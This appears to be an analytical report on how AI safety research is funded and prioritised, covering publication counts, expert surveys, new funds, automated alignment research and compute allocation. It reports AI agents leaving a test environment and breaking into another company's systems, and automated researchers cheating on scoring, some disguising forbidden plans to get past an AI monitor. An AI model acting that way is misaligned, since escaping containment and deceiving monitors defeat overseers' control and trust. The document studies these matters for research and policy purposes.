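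Three areas had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

- *model organisms of misalignment*, which are simple models that show deception or other worrying behaviour, so that researchers can test remedies on them;
- *multi-agent safety*, or the risks that arise when AI systems interact;
- *safety by design*, meaning new kinds of AI that are safe by construction, for instance because a proof shows how they will behave.

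Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on controlling untrusted AI systems, but they left the topic off this list, presumably because they expected companies to become more interested in it. Their forecast makes the study more useful than a simple count of papers, because funders should avoid an empty area that companies are about to enter but may do a lot of good in one that companies have no reason to enter.

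Companies leave much of their research unpublished. A company may want to keep an advantage over its competitors, hide its defences from attackers, keep results from foreign governments, or avoid the trouble of writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, because a description of a defence can help people get past it. So robustness is probably less neglected than it appears from its ten published papers.

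Comparing companies is even harder. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to estimate from titles how much of each company's research is about safety. It cautions that Google DeepMind's figures come from an index of papers, while the other companies' figures come from posts on their websites. A company that posts its safety work on its website and publishes its other research elsewhere will look more focused on safety than it is.

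### The 4% figure for deployed systems

Strauss and colleagues studied what happens after a company releases a model, which Delaney and colleagues had left out of scope. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution in proportion to its number of authors.

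Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with what Strauss and colleagues call high-risk areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Six company papers and 16 university papers were about AI's effects on behaviour. None of them covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued Character.ai over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

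The 4% is a share of all the generative AI papers, not of the safety papers, and it comes from a search for particular words. The search would count a paper on using a language model to analyse financial news because it contains the word "financial", even if the paper had nothing to do with safety. Only 18% of the finance papers concerned safety at all. The search would also miss a study of how people use ChatGPT at work unless it included one of the chosen words. The figure therefore measures attention to certain subjects and could overstate or understate research on deployed systems. In a separate check, two language models classified roughly 15–35% of papers on testing and evaluation as dealing seriously with conditions after release, with little difference between companies and universities.

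The universities' own low share suggests that commercial incentives are not the whole explanation. Another explanation, from Strauss and colleagues, is that outsiders cannot get the data. Companies hold the records of what users ask, how models answer and what goes wrong, and sharing these records could embarrass the companies or give opponents evidence to use against them in court. If lack of access is the main obstacle, a grant will not remove it. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples and accredited auditors more data, with legal protection for companies that share it.

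Counts of company papers are also becoming less reliable. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding results for competitive reasons. Counts can also miss published work. The study's data lacked the full record of one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all of OpenAI's other work combined.

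### Few papers can mean several things

Silva found one paper on biological risk in six years of conferences, but that count is poor evidence that hardly anyone works on the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute has a programme on the dangerous uses of scientific AI and, for good reasons, publishes no details. The collection may also include relevant work under other labels, because each paper has only one main category. For example, a method for filtering biological text out of training data could be classed as a safeguard.

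Content moderation has little published research for a different reason. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely. Companies do this work internally, and the public does not know how well it succeeds.

An area can also have few papers because it is too hard, or because researchers have finished most of the work. Companies published two papers on safety by design, which fits equally well whether they are ignoring a promising idea or have looked at it and given up. The IAPS survey doesn't settle the matter, because specialists disagreed sharply about whether $10m would bring progress on AI whose safety people can verify mathematically. The Singapore Consensus describes the science of child safety as comparatively mature, so a fall in the number of papers on it might be a sign of success. In that case, the money should go towards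 getting companies to use what is known.

The case for new funding is stronger for chatbot addiction and loss of skills. Two studies that used different methods and mostly different papers found almost no research on either. Neither problem is solved, and a company or university could run a useful experiment within months. The main doubt is whether psychology or medical journals already contain this research, which a librarian could check in a week.

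A crowded area may still need outside money. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to do plenty of research on safety evaluations, because regulators demand them and good results help sales. But a company has an incentive to design tests that its own models will pass, and an outside firm that wants the company's business has an incentive to be lenient. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to pay for independent tests, no matter how many the companies produce. A popular area may also lack one kind of evidence. About 94% of the safety papers Silva examined relied on automated measurements, while 1.1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems.

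### Whether good applicants go without money

Delaney and colleagues say nobody should choose grants from their counts alone. A funder also has to consider whether an approach is likely to work, whether it would bring other benefits or do harm, and whether the funder is the right one to support it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise tries to identify who is best placed to deal with each unsolved problem, because different kinds of problem call for different responses. More experiments may help where scientists disagree, but a standards body may have to act where companies' practices conflict with established safety standards.

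Even then, a funder needs people who can do the work. If an area has few papers and no qualified applicants, the first grant should probably train people. If it has good applicants who lack only money, a funder can solve the problem at once.

Rejection rates are poor evidence that good proposals go unfunded. AISI's Alignment Project funded about one applicant in 13, which would be the right number if the other 12 had sent in weak proposals. The quality of the best rejected proposals is more informative, and funders occasionally look at it. Open Philanthropy's staff did so in 2015, when they added enough to the Future of Life Institute's grants to fund every proposal that the panel ranked among the strongest. The shortfall that year was only a little over a million dollars. Coefficient Giving expected to turn down some good proposals in 2026 despite its larger budget, partly because they fell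 outside its main priorities. Some capable people therefore probably go without its money, though other funders may support them.

A funder could learn which safety problems are neglected by tracking the applicants it rejects. AISI rejected 41 shortlisted proposals for the Alignment Project. A year later, it could ask those applicants whether they did the research anyway, who paid for it, and, if they did not do it, what they worked on instead. If most of the game theory applicants had found other funding and most of the cognitive science applicants had dropped their projects, AISI would have better evidence about where to spend next than a count of papers would give it.

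This would still miss people who never applied. Researchers seldom write a proposal on a subject that no call mentions, so the most neglected areas will also have the fewest rejected applicants. A funder who suspects an area is neglected could offer a few small planning grants and see who applies. If nobody does, the area probably lacks researchers.

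## How well research priorities hold up as AI advances

A funder making a three-year grant has to predict which problems will still matter in three years, and AI can change a good deal in three months. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed people who work on national security. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that the survey opened on 30 April, soon after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared, and closed on 15 July, just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Many respondents had already revised their own predictions in the previous few months. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* acknowledges that the summer's incidents would surely have influenced the answers, so some of them were probably out of date by the time they were published.

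### The Hugging Face break-in and the 2025 ratings

The experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed in early 2025 thought it important to prevent a model from copying its own weights to another machine, but doubted that $10m would bring much progress. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident gives people who dismissed this research because escaping AI seemed far-fetched a reason to reconsider.

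But the respondents were rating a different event, in which an AI steals its own weights and finds enough hardware to run them on. The agents broke into a stranger's computers, which has at least as much to do with monitoring AI agents and with the security of groups of agents, ranked fourth and eighth in the survey. The incident therefore counts for or against the ranking depending on which area one matches it to. With 105 areas on the list, almost any incident will resemble one near the top and another near the bottom.

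The break-in also does not show whether the experts were right about tractability. OpenAI's containment may have failed for lack of knowledge or because staff did not apply known precautions. Even a complete account of the failure would not show what an extra $10m of research would have achieved.

One incident could not test the whole ranking, because the respondents gave no probabilities that an event could contradict. For the next survey, the organizers could list in advance which kinds of incident would count as evidence for each area, then count them over several years. That would stop people from waiting until an incident happens to decide which area it supports.

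### Who inspired the multi-agent call

Respondents to the 2025 survey rated research on groups of interacting AI agents highly. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, with support from Google.org, opened a call for proposals on the subject. They offered up to $10m, the same sum that O'Brien and colleagues had asked respondents to imagine. The timing and the matching sum do not establish that the survey led to the funding.

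The funders do not mention the IAPS survey when they explain the call. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* names three papers that inspired it, all from organizations behind the fund, and credits more than a dozen earlier works. In its paper, Google DeepMind argues that very capable AI could emerge from a network of specialized systems instead of a single one. ARIA's paper describes infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts with one another. The foundation's report covers failures that can only arise among multiple agents, such as collusion and conflict.

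Someone at one of the funders may still have read the survey, but a simpler explanation is that the experts and the funders had both noticed companies starting to deploy agents in large numbers. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind expects that millions of agents from different organizations will soon negotiate and trade with one another, while most safety evaluations still test one model at a time.

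The call has four priority areas: realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces; how groups of agents behave; the security of the systems agents use to establish identity and reputation; and ways to monitor and control agents already in use. Because these areas share one fund, each will get much less than the $10m the survey's respondents had in mind. Grants can be up to $1m over one or two years, so the fund can pay for ten large projects or a few dozen small ones.

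The call also partly tests the forecast by Delaney and colleagues, who thought companies had little incentive to study multi-agent safety. A company is now helping to pay for this work, but through a small joint fund for outside researchers. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve some of the problems and leave others unaddressed, which is close to what Delaney and colleagues predicted.

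Published priorities clearly affect funding when a funder writes them, as Open Philanthropy did in 2025. The influence of outsiders' lists is harder to detect. A researcher could compare areas that were growing equally fast before the survey came out and check whether the highly rated ones grew faster afterward. Incidents may influence priorities more than any list does. Britain's October 2026 package included a unit to investigate rogue AI agents, three months after the Hugging Face break-in, although the timing does not prove a connection.

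### How expected dates change the order

If very capable AI arrives early, work that people can use at once gains an advantage over slower theory. In a hypothetical case, a monitoring tool will be ready in a year and is worth 3 units of good. A theory programme takes six years and is worth 10 units, but only if it finishes before very capable AI arrives. The theory programme is the better choice if that AI arrives in ten years, but it is worth nothing if the AI arrives in three.

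| Chance that the AI arrives in three years | Expected value of the tool | Expected value of the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 60% | 3 | 4 |
| 20% | 3 | 8 |

A funder who thinks the early date is more likely than not should still choose the theory, unless they put the probability of that date above 70%. The value of a slow project depends on the whole range of dates a funder considers possible, not only the most likely one, and on how much more the project would achieve than a faster one.

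Training follows a similar pattern. If a newcomer needs two years to become productive, a training grant produces one year of useful work before the early date and eight before the late one. A funder who is nearly certain of the early date would do better to hire experienced engineers away from other work.

AI company leaders' forecasts give funders little help with timing, because the forecasts differ and the leaders have commercial reasons to sound confident. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists when leaders of large AI companies expect to automate AI research fully. One company's leaders said mid-2027, and another's said between 2028 and 2035. If the first date is right, a grant made in October 2026 would have less than a year to produce useful results before then.

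AI might speed up slow research. If automated mathematicians could cut the six-year programme to two years, it would finish before even the early date, and short timelines would no longer be a reason against it.

### A $160m bet on theory

Coefficient Giving has made a large bet that AI can speed up theory. In July 2026, Resolution, a new non-profit that launched as Sequent, announced a $160m grant from Coefficient Giving, slightly more than the funder's total technical safety grants in 2025. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

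Resolution's founders come from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They think AI companies mostly react to failures as they find them. A company can see that a model behaves well in tests, but has no principled reason to expect the same behaviour during long tasks in the outside world, which nobody can safely try out in advance.

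A theory might supply that reason. For example, a mathematician might prove that a training method reduces the rate of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough data and training time and some assumptions about how the model learns. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplified assumptions and then bring actual training as close to them as possible. It does not expect to prove it for real neural networks.

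Automation is relevant to theoretical research because AI systems have begun to do original mathematics. Resolution cites the recent disproof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures in geometry. Automated researchers also produce a great deal of work that looks like progress but isn't. Resolution argues that theory has an advantage over pure experiment here, because a proof, or even part of one, gives people a second way to filter out false results.

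The bet goes against the preference for testing and monitoring among respondents to the 2025 survey. Resolution lists learning theory and agent foundations among the areas it finds exciting, but the respondents rated neither highly, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus dropped agent foundations from its main report.

Some of this conflict comes from the survey's question. Respondents judged what $10m would achieve in two years, at a time when AI was much worse at mathematics. Resolution has 16 times as much money and expects AI to do much of the work, so the tractability ratings are a poor guide to its chances. The importance ratings don't have this limitation, because respondents had to assume that the research problems had been solved. Resolution's founders believe that a complete theory of deep learning would make some alignment problems trivial. The three people who rated the importance of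 deep learning theory evidently did not, and AI's progress in mathematics does not settle the disagreement.

Resolution says it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and it is not confident that automation will work in time. It expects to compete with other groups for experienced researchers and does not plan to train beginners, which fits its belief that superintelligence could arrive within a few years. The loss of staff may be one reason AISI no longer expects to run another programme like the Alignment Project this year.

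The grant's terms do not resolve those doubts. The first $108m is base funding, and the other $52m depends on hiring and on how much computing the organization needs. According to the announcement, none of it depends on research results. Resolution would also consider it useful to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard. That aim is reasonable, and an independent group can report such obstacles more freely than a company can, but it means that almost any outcome could count as success. Coefficient Giving would learn more from the grant if it wrote down now which findings would make it stop funding the work.

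### What automated researchers have done

The best evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, they assigned five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain a small open-weight model.

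1. The agents started from a survey of earlier research, which other agents had compiled.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test data or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.
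5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each training method on each test by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original performance and a perfect one. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve performance on even one test scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

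On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held in models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results. Five agents cost roughly $960 for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the chips, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours, at $150 an hour.

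Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The agents could test an idea, see its score and revise it, while the humans submitted one idea and never learned how it scored. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same 48 hours, chips and scoreboard.

In a further trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agent used only about 2,400 training examples, and within about 60 hours the retrained model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the score came from the same kind of audit that the agent had been trying to improve on, so it is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen material. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship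 programme, and the company would benefit if people trusted its models to do such work.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. A few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents did not try very hard to hide their cheating, and agents that tried harder might have succeeded.

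### What to fund before AI can do it

The study covers the part of alignment research that is easiest to automate, because a method's success can be measured with a number. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines the parts that lack such a measure. Two of its four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, later helped found Resolution, so the warning comes partly from people now betting on automation.

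Researchers have difficulty knowing whether a test measures what matters. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they test for substitutes such as honesty and then judge how much the results mean. People often judge badly, and an AI system that learns from their approval will get better at producing mistakes they don't notice.

Evidence from several tests is also hard to combine. Suppose a dangerous model would pass any one of five safety tests 20% of the time. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, the model will pass all five about once in 3,000 times. If they all share the same flaw, it will pass all five 20% of the time. Each test result could therefore be correct and the conclusion that the model is safe still disastrously wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make this worse, because copies of one AI system share the same training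 and tend to make the same errors. The agents in the August study did converge, with 98% of their methods on flattery using the same basic technique.

A funder can therefore ask when people will need a proposal's result and when AI could produce it reliably. Developing another method for raising a model's score on a public test is now a poor use of a three-year grant, unless human researchers can do something AI agents can't. ARIA used much the same reasoning when it cancelled its £18m award.

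Funders have more reason to pay for what automated researchers lack. Chen and colleagues point out that an automated researcher needs a test whose score it can try to improve. They want better ways to predict failures that nobody has seen yet, and to turn a few worrying conversations into a reliable test. Their argument strengthens the survey's most dependable finding, its support for the science of evaluation, though their results weaken the case for some other research done by hand. Studying people's real conversations with chatbots will also still require someone to win those people's trust.

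Waiting for AI to do the research is risky because automation may come late or produce work that nobody can check. Most of the people able to check it will have done such research themselves, so funders who stop supporting beginners may later have too few reviewers to check AI's work. A sensible compromise is to fund uncertain cases for one year and renew the grant only if AI still can't do the work.

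Bowkis and colleagues list choosing between research areas among the tasks that are hard to supervise. An AI system could draft a funder's priorities today, but the funder would have no quick way to tell whether they were good, because there is no quick way to judge priorities that people write either.

### How much computing time safety should get

If machines do more of the research, computing time becomes a larger part of the budget. An AI company then has to divide that time among safety research, research that makes its models more capable, and serving paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for one company overseen by a regulator.

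The model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The danger of losing control of AI grows with its capability, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe, but may not take more than a set amount of service away from customers or delay any advance by more than a year.

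Extra computing for safety can be taken from customer service or from capability research. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow before the most dangerous systems arrive. It also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become free when capability research ends. Gan compares how much taking computing from each source reduces danger per unit of service customers lose.

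The answer depends on how many of those freed chips customers could use. If they could use nearly all of them, delay would harm customers a lot, so it is better to take some of their computing now. If they could not, delay would do little harm, and capability research should give up some computing too. In the main version of the model, the better choice changes when customers could use 63.5% of all computing after the race ends.

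The table shows the main result when customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months. Gan takes the assumed 75% risk at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant extra safety | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
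| Most of the extra safety early | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |

Spending early cuts the risk by almost seven points more than spreading the same sacrifice evenly, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. The company also gives up less by using computing early, when it has fewer chips and its models are less useful to customers. At this budget, also slowing capability research would lower the risk by less than one more point.

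Automated safety research could weaken the case for spending early, because waiting may be better if the same share of computing produces much more safety knowledge later. In the main version of Gan's model, safety research would have to become more than about three times as productive over the period before waiting could become the better choice, and even that might not be enough. Nobody has measured how fast the productivity of safety research is rising.

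The percentages follow from assumed risks, so they are not forecasts. If danger continues after the 18 months, one version of the rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The choice of who should pay also depends on an assumption about how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Changing it can lower the tipping point from 63.5% to 43%, or raise it so high that capability research should always contribute. The model also leaves out rivals' reactions, and it treats safety research as a single activity, so it cannot guide a choice between monitoring and theory.

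Gan nevertheless concludes that when capability research takes more than 64% of Anthropic's computing, some of that computing should go to safety instead, because slowing capability research slightly would cause so little delay. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research may be below 64%. Anthropic has estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing, but the estimate comes from rough labels applied during a single week. To enforce any such rule, a regulator would first have to make companies keep better records.
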